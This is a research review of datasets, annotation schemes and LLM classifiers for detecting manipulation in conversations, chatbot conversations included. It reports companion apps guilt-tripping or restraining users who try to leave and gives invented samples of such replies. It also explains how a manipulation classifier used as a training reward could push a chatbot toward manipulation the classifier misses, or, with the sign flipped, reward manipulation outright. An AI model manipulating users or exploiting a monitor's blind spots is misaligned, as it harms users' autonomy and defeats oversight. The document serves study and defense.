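# Manipulation recognition datasets and classifiers, and their reuse as optimization targets

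## What are manipulation recognition datasets and classifiers, and how can they be reused?

A manipulation recognition dataset is a collection of conversations, each labeled with whether one speaker manipulates the other and by what means. Researchers use these datasets to build and test classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely a new conversation is to contain manipulation. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Later work has increasingly studied chatbots, which people now ask personal questions and which run on large language models (programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text).

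This invented exchange shows what the notes look like. A user tells her companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend, that she is switching it off for the weekend to stay with her sister. The app replies, "Of course, go. I'll be here by myself. I just thought our talks meant something to you." A better reply might have been, "Have a good trip. Tell me about it on Monday if you feel like it."

| | Guilt-tripping reply | Plain reply |
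|---|---|---|
| Manipulative? | Yes | No |
| Tactic | Guilt-tripping | None |
| Weakness it plays on | Readiness to blame herself | None |
| Annotator's confidence, 1 to 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Classifier's score, 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

A human annotator fills in every row but the last, and those entries make up the label. The classifier produces the score from the text alone. The tactic's name comes from a taxonomy, a list of tactics with definitions that annotators and classifiers work from. Taxonomies differ, and the one in *MentalManip* has no entry for guilt-tripping, so an annotator using it would probably choose "playing the victim role" or "accusation" for the same words.

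### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Persuasion is any attempt to change a belief or choice, including by open argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, instead of offering reasons the person can assess. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, likewise treats manipulation as the subset of persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason.

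Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of the candidates into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery that leads a person into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each has problems. If "bypassing reason" means escaping thought altogether, it covers subliminal advertising but hardly anything that people do to one another. A looser reading includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, which few people would call manipulative. Trickery does not seem to cover nagging, and most writers who describe manipulation as pressure say this only of some manipulation.

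Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, offer a narrower account that much of the AI literature has borrowed. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which one person intentionally and covertly steers another's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. Persuasion, by contrast, means offering reasons that someone can evaluate. They argue that secrecy is central to manipulation because people can weigh and discount an influence they know about.

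These accounts classify an open guilt trip differently. Suppose the user's mother tells her, "If you don't come on Sunday I'll be hurt, and I'm telling you so because I want you to come." She hides neither her aim nor her method. On the pressure account this is manipulation, and Noggle observes that people commonly count guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging as manipulation even though they are hard for the target to miss. Susser and colleagues answer that, strictly speaking, a target who sees what is going on has not been manipulated, and they suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a person who knows of the influence and assents to it is being persuaded, while one who knows and does not assent is being coerced. An annotator who must choose one label could therefore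 call the mother's sentence manipulation, persuasion or coercion.

An either-or definition like the one above can count a guilt trip as manipulation whenever it plays on a weakness. Joel Rudinow proposed a similar definition in 1978, describing manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This fits ordinary usage better than secrecy alone. But, as Noggle says of all such definitions, it doesn't explain what the two halves have in common that makes both manipulation.

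For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues break the problem down into four criteria and find difficulties with each:

- Incentives: would the behavior have raised the system's score in training? An incentive is no proof of manipulation, since a system may never act on it. Nor is it strictly necessary, because an untrained system could produce manipulative text by chance.
- Intent: can we understand the system as planning how its behavior will serve some objective? Researchers do not agree on how to measure this. Without it, though, a definition would also catch accidents.
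- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of the influence? Asking people directly may prompt them to say yes, and even a system's designers may not fully understand what it does.
- Harm: does the influence leave the person worse off? Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people seldom bother to change a default. That looks like a benefit, yet it works by going around deliberation.

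Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation always does because it tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which follows only if the attempt works and the resulting change goes against the person's interests. The law can be narrower, as in Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A conversation that any annotator would mark as manipulative may therefore be legal.

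Most of these criteria concern things that a transcript does not contain. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that she feels alone and has no one to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden incentive to make her dependent might offer itself as the one place she can come to. Much milder words of comfort could serve the same incentive or none, and a reader of the transcript could not tell which. Datasets therefore label tactics instead, which an annotator can point to in the text. This works, but tactics match the criteria only loosely. The *MentalManip* taxonomy has a technique called "persuasion or seduction", which covers charm, emotional appeal and even logical reasoning when the speaker uses them to lower someone's defenses. Susser and colleagues would ordinarily call logical reasoning persuasion, not manipulation.

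### From labels to scores

Researchers make a classifier in one of two ways. They can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on labelled conversations until its answers come close to the annotators', or they can prompt a general language model to judge whether a conversation contains manipulation. A language model prompted to score another model's output in this way is called an LLM judge. Either method can produce a score between 0 and 1, which a chosen threshold converts to a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but raises more false alarms.

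Precision, recall and false alarm rate measure how good a classifier's yes-or-no answers are. In an early test, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, about 583 film dialogues. Annotators had marked 399 as manipulative and 184 as harmless. The model flagged 345 dialogues, of which 272 were manipulative and 73 were harmless. Its precision, the share of flagged dialogues that were manipulative, was 272 out of 345, or 79 percent. Its recall, the share of manipulative dialogues that it flagged, was 272 out of 399, or 68 percent. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless dialogues that it flagged, was 73 out of 184, or 40 percent.

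Precision is the easiest of the three to misread, because it depends on how common manipulation is in the test data. About two thirds of those film dialogues were manipulative. If only one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, then in 10,000 conversations the model would catch 68 of the 100 manipulative ones and flag more than 3,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

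### What a reward is

A chatbot first learns to predict text. Its developers then ask people to rate or compare its replies, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this method teaches the chatbot to maximize a model of human judgement, not the judgement itself. Carroll and colleagues add that a system trained this way has an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation.

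An optimization target is a score that training pushes up or down. A manipulation classifier's score can easily become one because reinforcement learning needs only a number for each piece of text, which the classifier already provides.

### The uses of one score

The mildest use of a manipulation classifier is to show its score, or something derived from it, to a person as a warning, without training a model on the score. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface along these lines, which tags a chatbot's manipulative replies during the conversation, highlights the wording and names the tactic. The person warned can also be an auditor. *CogManip* (2026) compares 13 language models by having each one talk to the same simulated users and scoring the resulting 13,000 dialogues on 15 manipulation strategies.

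To filter training data, developers discard any text whose *s* is above a threshold. A filter with the recall and false alarm rate from the GPT-4 Turbo test would let through about a third of the manipulative conversations and discard two fifths of the harmless ones. The manipulation left in the data would be the kind the classifier is bad at detecting. However, the model trained on that data never receives *s* as a reward, so nothing pushes it to search for more manipulation of that kind.

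The penalty puts *s* inside the reward. If *R* is the ordinary reward, developers train the chatbot on *R* − λ*s*, where the weight λ (lambda) sets how much the classifier counts. Changing the minus to a plus turns the penalty into a reward for manipulation, *R* + λ*s*. Suppose that raters find the companion app's guilt-tripping reply rather touching and score it above the plain one, and add a third reply that induces the same guilt in wording the classifier does not recognize. With invented numbers and λ set to 1:

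| Reply | *R* | *s* | Penalty: *R* − λ*s* | Reward: *R* + λ*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-tripping | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Plain | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Guilt-tripping, unrecognized | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Without the classifier, training favors the obvious guilt trip. The penalty lowers that reply's score below the plain one's once λ passes 0.5, but the unrecognized guilt trip then scores highest. A larger λ cannot change this, because the classifier gives the unrecognized guilt trip the same score as the plain reply. Only a better classifier, or an ordinary reward that did not favor guilt trips, would help. Experiments would have to show whether chatbots actually find such wording in training. If the classifier's score is added to the reward instead of subtracted, the obvious guilt trip scores highest by a wide margin, and the developer has started to build a manipulative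 chatbot from the same data and code.

The fifth use is to put a taxonomy's definitions in a prompt, which requires no score or training. Definitions clear enough for annotators to recognize each tactic also work as instructions for a model. Researchers already use them this way in controlled studies. In one experimental condition, Akbulut and colleagues prompted a model to use specific manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. Shen and colleagues also cued a chatbot with manipulative tactics to measure the effect on people's beliefs. Anyone who can write a prompt can do the same without ethics review.

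### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law explains the difference between using a classifier as an alarm and using it as a training penalty, because a measure that is optimized tends to stop measuring what it did. The idea comes from Charles Goodhart's work in economics in the 1970s. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it in language models by training them against one reward model and scoring them with a second, fixed one that stood in for human judgement. As training went on, the first model's score kept rising, while the second's rose, peaked and then fell.

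The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how a measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimizing the measure produces only a very weak form of the law. If very large errors are common enough, the cases with the highest scores do worse on the true goal as their scores rise. A manipulation classifier's errors are the conversations it misjudges, so the effect of optimizing for its score depends heavily on how badly it misjudges the worst ones and whether training can reach them.

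Even a classifier used only as an alarm can come under some optimization pressure. Carroll and colleagues note that in recommender systems, repeated rounds of retraining and tuning can exert this pressure even when no single training run does. Similarly, a company that audits ten versions of a chatbot and ships the one with the lowest manipulation score has optimized slightly against its classifier.

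Wang and colleagues argue that detecting manipulative language is essential to protect potential victims, and that neither people nor existing moderation tools do it well unaided. They also acknowledge that someone could use their data to train a scam chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that well-meant uses have problems too, because monitoring for manipulation requires defining it first, and training models to be truthful, a related remedy, can backfire by rewarding subtler deception that is harder to detect.

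## How do researchers label manipulative tactics, and do annotators agree?

Many later datasets reuse steps that Wang and colleagues used to build *MentalManip*. They began with the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, which holds 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts. Film dialogue suited them because it is written by people and keeps the context that a single comment or post lacks. They replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2" to remove one possible source of bias.

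Manipulation is rare even in films, so annotators who read script dialogues at random would mostly label them non-manipulative. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for likely candidates in two ways. First, they searched the web for things that manipulative people say and compiled a list of 175 phrases, including "you are too sensitive", "know your place" and "it was not intentional". A dialogue became a candidate if one of its sentences contained a short phrase in full or most of a longer one. Second, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to flag manipulative dialogues across the whole corpus, checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues by hand and found that only 464 were manipulative. They used these hand-checked examples to train BERT, a smaller and older language model, to tell manipulation from ordinary nastiness, and then ran it on the dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged.

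The phrases yielded 1,406 dialogues and BERT 3,739. After the team removed duplicates and broken fragments, 4,876 remained for people to read.

Seventeen college students labeled the dialogues, with three students assigned to each. Each student first decided whether the dialogue contained manipulation. Students who said yes then chose up to three techniques and said whether there was a victim. If there was, they also chose up to two vulnerabilities that the manipulator was targeting. The options drew on psychologist George Simon's book *In Sheep's Clothing*. The eleven techniques are denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalization, playing the victim, playing the servant (passing off a selfish motive as service to a nobler cause), shaming or belittlement, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and persuasion or seduction. The five vulnerabilities are naivety, dependency, low self-esteem,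 over-responsibility (blaming oneself too readily) and over-intellectualization (assuming that hurtful behavior must have a good reason).

In one dialogue, a speaker tells a frightened companion that they would love being together and that there is nothing to worry about. An annotator marked the dialogue manipulative, chose the labels "persuasion or seduction" and "naivety", and rated their confidence 4 out of 5.

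A quality review cut the set to 4,000 dialogues, which Wang and colleagues released in two versions. The majority version keeps all 4,000 and uses the yes-or-no answer that at least two of the three annotators gave, which makes 2,818 dialogues manipulative. The consensus version keeps only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three gave the same answer. In both versions, a technique became a label only if at least two annotators had picked it. In 664 of the majority version's 2,818 manipulative dialogues, nearly a quarter, at least two annotators saw manipulation but no two picked the same technique.

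### What a kappa of 0.596 means

Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.596. It covers only the yes-or-no question. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer and Pₑ is the share who would have done so if everyone had handed out yeses and noes at random in the same overall proportions.

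Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be calculated from the published counts. All three student annotators agreed on 72.9 percent of the dialogues. On the other 27.1 percent they split two to one, so one of the three pairs agreed. The average agreement between two annotators was therefore P = 0.729 + 0.271/3 = 0.819. About 66 percent of all answers were yes, so two random answers would match with probability Pₑ = 0.661² + 0.339² = 0.552. Kappa is then (0.819 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552), or 0.596.

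Researchers conventionally call agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. A classifier trained on the majority version learns from data in which more than one label in four is contested.

More confident annotators did not agree with their colleagues more often, although with 17 people the comparison is weak. The students also said that long sessions made them see manipulation everywhere and that they recognized some of the films. They reported that in some dialogues both speakers were manipulating each other, which a form that allows only one "manipulator" records poorly.

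### Where later datasets find their conversations

Film dialogue is stylized, so several teams have looked for more realistic conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth et al., 2025) introduces MultiManip, a set of 220 three-person conversations from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar et al., 2025) introduces LegalCon, a set of 1,063 courtroom conversations. Many come from the US Supreme Court, but others come from staged television programs such as *The People's Court*.

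*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ReaMent, the dataset closest to everyday talk. Its 5,000 dialogues come from automatic transcripts of unscripted web videos and include the hesitations and interruptions that scripts leave out.

Software chose much of what the annotators saw. Khanna and colleagues gave a language model the definition of one technique at a time and told it to extract conversations that used it. Gao and colleagues selected dialogues with the *MentalManip* phrase list and a language model, then added some at random from those that neither had flagged. About two thirds of ReaMent is manipulative, but that proportion reflects the filter more than how common manipulation is in web videos. Annotators are unlikely to see manipulation that neither a phrase list nor a language model detects.

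ReaMent also used *MentalManip* to screen its annotators, who had to match at least 85 percent of the labels on 100 of its consensus dialogues. This excludes careless readers, but also careful ones who disagree with *MentalManip* about what counts as manipulation. Even among the 12 people who passed, kappa was only 0.52, and annotators disagreed on one dialogue in three. This may be because natural speech is harder to judge than film dialogue.

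Other teams use language models to generate the texts. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote both sides of each conversation from a prompt that gave the scenario, the possible outcomes, the outcome the chatbot should push for and the tactic it should use. In one example, an airport assistant guilt-trips a family into buying a fast pass. For *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 1,021 Polish texts in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Annotators then edited 563 of them to sound more like real young people.

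### Competing lists of tactics

Khanna and colleagues kept the eleven *MentalManip* techniques. Gao and colleagues dropped technique labels and asked annotators only whether manipulation was present. Sheshanarayana and colleagues wrote eleven techniques for the courtroom, including gaslighting, character attack and "framing the narrative". Their persuasion category, like the one in *MentalManip*, includes reasoning with people. That is a lawyer's job, so it is hard to say what a non-manipulative closing argument would look like under this scheme.

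Contro and colleagues preferred seven tactics that Noggle describes because, they argued, the public understands "peer pressure" better than "rationalization" or "brandishing anger". IMPACTeen has twenty techniques of social influence, including humor, flattery and gratitude, many of which are often harmless.

The datasets have different lists of tactics, so the same sentence can get different labels. A companion app's line "I'll be here by myself" would be "guilt-tripping" in ChatbotManip and LegalCon, and "guilt" or "show disappointment" in IMPACTeen. *MentalManip* has no exact label for it. Researchers have to decide which labels match before they can pool the datasets.

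| Dataset | Conversations | Who influences whom | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip (2024) | 4,000 film dialogues | One character, another | 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | Kappa 0.596, yes or no |
| MultiManip (2025) | 220 dialogues from *Survivor* | Contestants, one another | The same 11 techniques | Kappa 0.429, techniques and "none" |
| LegalCon (2025) | 1,063 courtroom transcripts, some staged | Parties, lawyers and judges, one another | 11 courtroom techniques | Kappa 0.68, yes or no; 0.59, who manipulates; alpha 0.41, techniques |
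| ReaMent (2025) | 5,000 dialogues from web videos | Speakers, one another | Yes or no only | Kappa 0.52 |
| ChatbotManip (2025) | 553 generated chats | Chatbot, simulated user | 7 tactics | Alpha 0.61, manipulation in general; 0.17 to 0.59, single tactics |
| IMPACTeen (2026) | 1,021 generated texts | Family, peers, teachers and media, teenagers | 20 techniques | Weighted kappa 0.414, presence of influence; overlap 0.359, techniques |

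The values in the last column are hard to compare because the teams asked different questions and used different statistics. The overlap score for IMPACTeen does not correct for chance agreement.

### Agreement on single tactics

Annotators agree more on whether a conversation is manipulative than on which technique it uses. In LegalCon, agreement falls from 0.68 on the yes-or-no question to 0.41 on techniques. MultiManip gave each dialogue the label that got the most votes from five annotators, but often few had chosen it. On average, only 1.8 of the five had chosen accusation for the dialogues that received that label. The average for brandishing anger was higher, at 2.8, even though the annotators complained that anger is hard to recognize without hearing a voice.

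Two annotators labelled the same IMPACTeen text differently. In the text, a mother objects to her son's ripped jeans, compares him with a smartly dressed classmate and says that their family has always cared about appearance. An annotator from the teenage group found four techniques: fear and anxiety, similarity, anticipatory regret, and "that's how we do it here". A communication expert found three: anticipatory regret, "that's how we do it here", and "everyone knows it". They shared two of the five techniques that either named, an overlap of 0.4, which is slightly above the dataset average. The expert assigned "everyone knows it" to the son, who had argued that everyone wears such jeans, so that difference is not a disagreement about the mother.

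For ChatbotManip, the answer depends heavily on the statistic. Contro and colleagues report both Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, for 100 conversations that three annotators each read:

| Tactic | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure (a small favor before the request) | 0.29 | 0.74 |
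| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging (undermining someone's self-image to win compliance) | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Alpha and AC1 differ in how much agreement their formulas attribute to chance. Suppose two annotators look for emotional blackmail in 100 conversations. Both say no to 90, both say yes to 2, and they disagree on 8, so they agree 92 percent of the time. Because 94 percent of their answers are no, alpha's formula puts chance agreement at about 89 percent. That leaves little agreement above chance, and alpha is about 0.29. AC1's formula treats chance agreement as small when one answer is this common. It puts chance agreement at about 11 percent, and AC1 is 0.91.

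Contro and colleagues favor AC1 because their data are lopsided, with four fifths of the conversations written to be manipulative. That is a fair reason to use AC1 for the general label, but alpha is more useful for a rare tactic. A classifier has to learn the tactic from the conversations that either annotator flagged, and in the example the annotators agree on only 2 of those 10.

Annotators have low agreement on gaslighting, as measured by AC1, possibly because its definition is so broad. It covers causing people to doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice, which includes a good deal of sales talk. Annotators found gaslighting in 56 percent of the conversations in which the chatbot was instructed only to be persuasive.

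Two more choices weaken the single-tactic labels. Most of the 553 conversations had only one reviewer, and Contro and colleagues counted a tactic as present whenever its average rating on a seven-point scale was 4 or more. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, then 4 is the neutral midpoint, and a conversation could be labeled as negging when its reviewer neither agreed nor disagreed that the tactic was present.

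### Goodbyes to companion apps

Annotator agreement in one study of companion apps looks almost too high compared with these figures. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app.

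Two of the authors read the replies and agreed on six categories:

- Premature exit: the reply makes users feel that they are leaving too soon.
- Fear of missing out: it hints at a reward for staying.
- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- Emotional pressure to respond: it presses the user with questions.
- Ignoring the goodbye: it carries on as if the user had not sent one.
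- Physical or coercive restraint: it suggests, literally or as a metaphor, that the user may not go.

The same two authors then coded the replies. Alpha was 0.91 for the Chai app and between 0.97 and 1.00 for the rest. The 1.00 was for Flourish, a wellness app, and shows only that both coders found no manipulation in any of its 200 replies. Across the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies fell into one of the categories, with rates from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz.

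De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4, said goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones. People who got the plain farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average, while those who got "*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave* 'No, you're not going.'" sent 1.59. The mildest reply, in which the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left, was the most effective. People who got it sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after the plain farewell.

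The category names poorly reflected why people stayed. Curiosity explained why people kept talking after a hint at something more, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect, although "I exist solely for you, remember?" seems meant only to provoke guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them people repeated that they were leaving.

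### Do narrow categories make labels reliable?

The other datasets mostly suggest that the high agreement on the farewell categories is not due to their narrowness. ChatbotManip defines guilt-tripping about as narrowly as "premature exit", but its alpha for guilt-tripping was 0.23. This low agreement can't be because the annotators hadn't learned the definitions, since they had to match every tactic to its definition in a screening test to get the job.

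The farewell task was easier in several other ways. The coders judged one short reply, sent just after the user had said what she wanted to do, and they knew only the chatbot could be the manipulator. ChatbotManip annotators read a conversation of ten turns or more and rated eight statements about it, whereas LegalCon annotators read about 1,000 words of argument in which either side might be manipulating the other.

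IMPACTeen offers a better test, because the same 25 people answered different questions about the same texts. All the questions were specific, but agreement varied enormously:

| Question | Weighted or plain kappa |
|---|---|
| Did the target give in? | 0.914 |
| How strongly did the target resist? | 0.680 |
| Is influence present? | 0.414 |
| How openly does the influencer show the intention? | 0.303 |
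| How serious could the consequences be? | 0.143 |

Annotators agreed much more about events in the text than about motives or likely harms. The highest agreement score, 0.914, was for whether the target gave in, but it makes agreement look stronger than it was. Annotators answered "hard to assess" about 45 percent of the time on that question, and Szczęsny and colleagues left those answers out of the calculation.

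Writing down what counts as each category also seems to improve agreement, even if the categories themselves don't change. In *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between parents and teenagers about health, two authors labeled communication mistakes in 12 dialogues and reached a kappa of only 0.28. They discussed their differences, wrote a rule for each kind of mistake, then labeled another 12 dialogues and reached 0.70. The sample is tiny, and two people who have just discussed their disagreements would probably agree more even without written rules. But the farewell coders had the same advantage, since they had worked out their categories together from the replies they went on to code.

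Narrow definitions help when they turn a judgement about a person into a question about words on the page. Coders can answer "Does the reply imply that the chatbot will suffer?" from the text, but not "Is the chatbot exploiting low self-esteem?" It is still unknown how close coders from outside the project would come to the reported agreement of 0.91 to 1.00. To find out, De Freitas and colleagues would need to give the six definitions to outside coders, and ideally ask a second group only whether each reply is manipulative.

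Reliable categories also miss some manipulation because they are narrow. The farewell scheme, for example, has no category for a chatbot that makes its user dependent on it over months and then says goodbye graciously.

### What the transcripts leave out

The speakers in these datasets are film characters, contestants in a game that rewards scheming, litigants (some of them on television) and language models. None of the datasets starts from people who report being manipulated. ReaMent has real speakers, but its dialogues average four turns and about 80 words, which is too short to show manipulation that works by slow pressure.

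Most of the material is in English. The scenarios in *CogManip* are in Chinese and English, but the English is a machine translation, and two bilingual experts checked only a tenth of it. The English version of IMPACTeen is also a machine translation. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) uses a larger non-English collection of more than 9,500 Ukrainian and Russian posts from the messaging service Telegram, labeled for ten techniques. These posts are written for an audience and contain no replies.

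Most of these datasets rely on a few annotators with similar backgrounds. MultiManip used five undergraduates, and LegalCon was labeled by its own four authors. All seven ChatbotManip annotators had degrees, and six were between 25 and 34. IMPACTeen is the exception, with teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts labeling the same texts, although its teenagers were 18 or 19 and each group had only five members. A dataset like this can record that a mother and a psychologist disagree, whereas a majority vote hides the disagreement and a consensus version drops the dialogue entirely. Gao and colleagues, among others, test their classifiers on consensus versions, which leaves out the cases that people found hard.

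Some teams now use even fewer people. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark of how speakers manipulate information in conversation, used a group of GPT-based agents to produce the labels and had two graduate students relabel 100 samples as a check. Sheshanarayana and colleagues had tried language models as annotators for LegalCon and found them inadequate, though they used earlier models. Agreement between the agents and the students would show that others can reproduce the labels, but not that the person being spoken to would judge the conversation the same way.

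Intent is the hardest thing to identify. The *MentalManip* definition requires that the manipulator benefit, and annotators have to guess at the benefit from a few lines of dialogue. Generated conversations avoid this problem because whoever writes the prompt knows what the chatbot was trying to do. Shen and colleagues wrote a hidden incentive into the prompt and let the model choose among tactics that work on emotions, attention or social norms. *CogManip* has its judges read the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. Users don't see this reasoning, and it may still leave out what drove the reply.

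Where a chatbot's instructions are known, annotators' labels match them only roughly. Contro and colleagues' annotators saw manipulation in 84 percent of the conversations in which the chatbot was told to manipulate, 75 percent of those in which it was told only to persuade, and 10 percent of those in which it was supposed to be helpful. Judging by these results, annotators can tell a chatbot told to manipulate or persuade from a helpful one, but they can barely tell the first two apart.

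## How well do models recognize manipulation?

Recent models catch most obvious manipulation, but they also flag a good deal of harmless conversation. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, as an LLM judge on 4,000 replies to users written by two small open models. These two models were set up to work a hidden aim into half of the replies, such as promoting a product, playing on the reader's fears or inventing a consensus. When the prompt asked only whether a reply was manipulative, GPT-5.4 missed 27 percent of the replies with a hidden aim and flagged 10 percent of the clean ones.

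GPT-5.4 did better when the prompt described the particular aim, with a miss rate of 18 percent and a false alarm rate of 11 percent. But an auditor seldom knows the aim beforehand. When the prompt described all ten kinds of aim in the study, GPT-5.4 still missed 18 percent, and its false alarm rate rose to 21 percent. These were also easy cases, since each reply pursued one aim fairly openly in a single message.

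Newer models were not clearly better judges. When the prompt named no aim, GPT-4.1 missed 20 percent of manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the others. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms but missed more. Of two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 missed 52 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2 percent and wrongly flagged 66 percent. Much of the difference between models seems to come from how readily they call a reply manipulative. Srivastav and colleagues also read the written reasoning of another such model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained away manipulative replies as benign.

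General-purpose models do worse on human-labeled conversations. Gao and colleagues tested three 2025 models, without examples or extra training, on LegalCon and on the consensus versions of MentalManip and ReaMent. They also trained a small model, MiniCPM3-4B, on dialogues from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of dialogues that each model classified correctly.

| | MentalManip (films) | ReaMent (web videos) | LegalCon (courtrooms) |
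|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 69.1 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained on the dataset | 78.6 | 80.0 | 91.3 |

On the film dialogues, GPT-5 Chat nearly always answered yes. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 387 of the 403 manipulative dialogues and 144 of the 180 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 80 percent. On the courtroom transcripts, it missed 69 of 127 manipulative exchanges and wrongly flagged only 4 of 81 harmless ones. One likely reason for the misses is that LegalCon's labels count a lot of ordinary advocacy as manipulation, which a general model is unlikely to flag. If so, these scores partly measure how far the model's criteria for manipulation differ from the annotators'.

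### The 2024 baselines

The same problem appeared in the first tests on MentalManip. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, with no examples in its prompt, classified 65.7 percent of the consensus test dialogues correctly. Calling every dialogue manipulative would have scored about 69 percent. GPT-4 Turbo also flagged 312 of the 899 harmless dialogues in the full consensus version as manipulative, or 34.7 percent. The 40 percent false alarm rate in the first worked example differs because it covers only the 184 harmless dialogues in the test set. Two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, flagged 895 and 879 of the 899.

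Three labeled examples in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo to 72.4 percent. Fine-tuning on MentalManip itself raised Llama-2-13B from 69.6 percent to 76.8 percent, and RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 76.6 percent. Fine-tuning on existing datasets about toxic speech, stress or depression hardly helped. Llama-2-13B still classified nearly every dialogue as manipulative, while RoBERTa, after training on hateful comments from the Fox News website, flagged none of the manipulative dialogues.

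Naming the techniques was much harder. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model named every technique in the label and no others. GPT-4 Turbo did this for 11 percent of manipulative dialogues, and for 22 percent when given two examples. It named too many techniques, and when it named "playing the victim role", it was right less than 6 percent of the time. It also missed about three quarters of the dialogues labeled "brandishing anger".

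Some of the answers scored as mistakes may be correct. A label needed two annotators' votes, so a model that named a technique only one annotator had seen was marked wrong on that dialogue.

### Better prompts

Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, had GPT-4 summarize what each speaker intended before judging whether the dialogue was manipulative. On 875 consensus dialogues, accuracy rose from 67.7 to 72.6 percent. Missed manipulative dialogues fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Two people checked the summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues and found that 82 percent identified the right manipulator.

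With the original prompt, GPT-4 missed 31 percent of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 36 percent of the harmless ones. Ma and colleagues concentrated on misses because GPT-4 made about twice as many of them as false alarms, but the sample also contained more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as harmless ones. Their new prompt lowered the miss rate to 21 percent and raised the false alarm rate to 41 percent. That suits a service that offers help to possible victims, but not a monitor that reads millions of ordinary chats.

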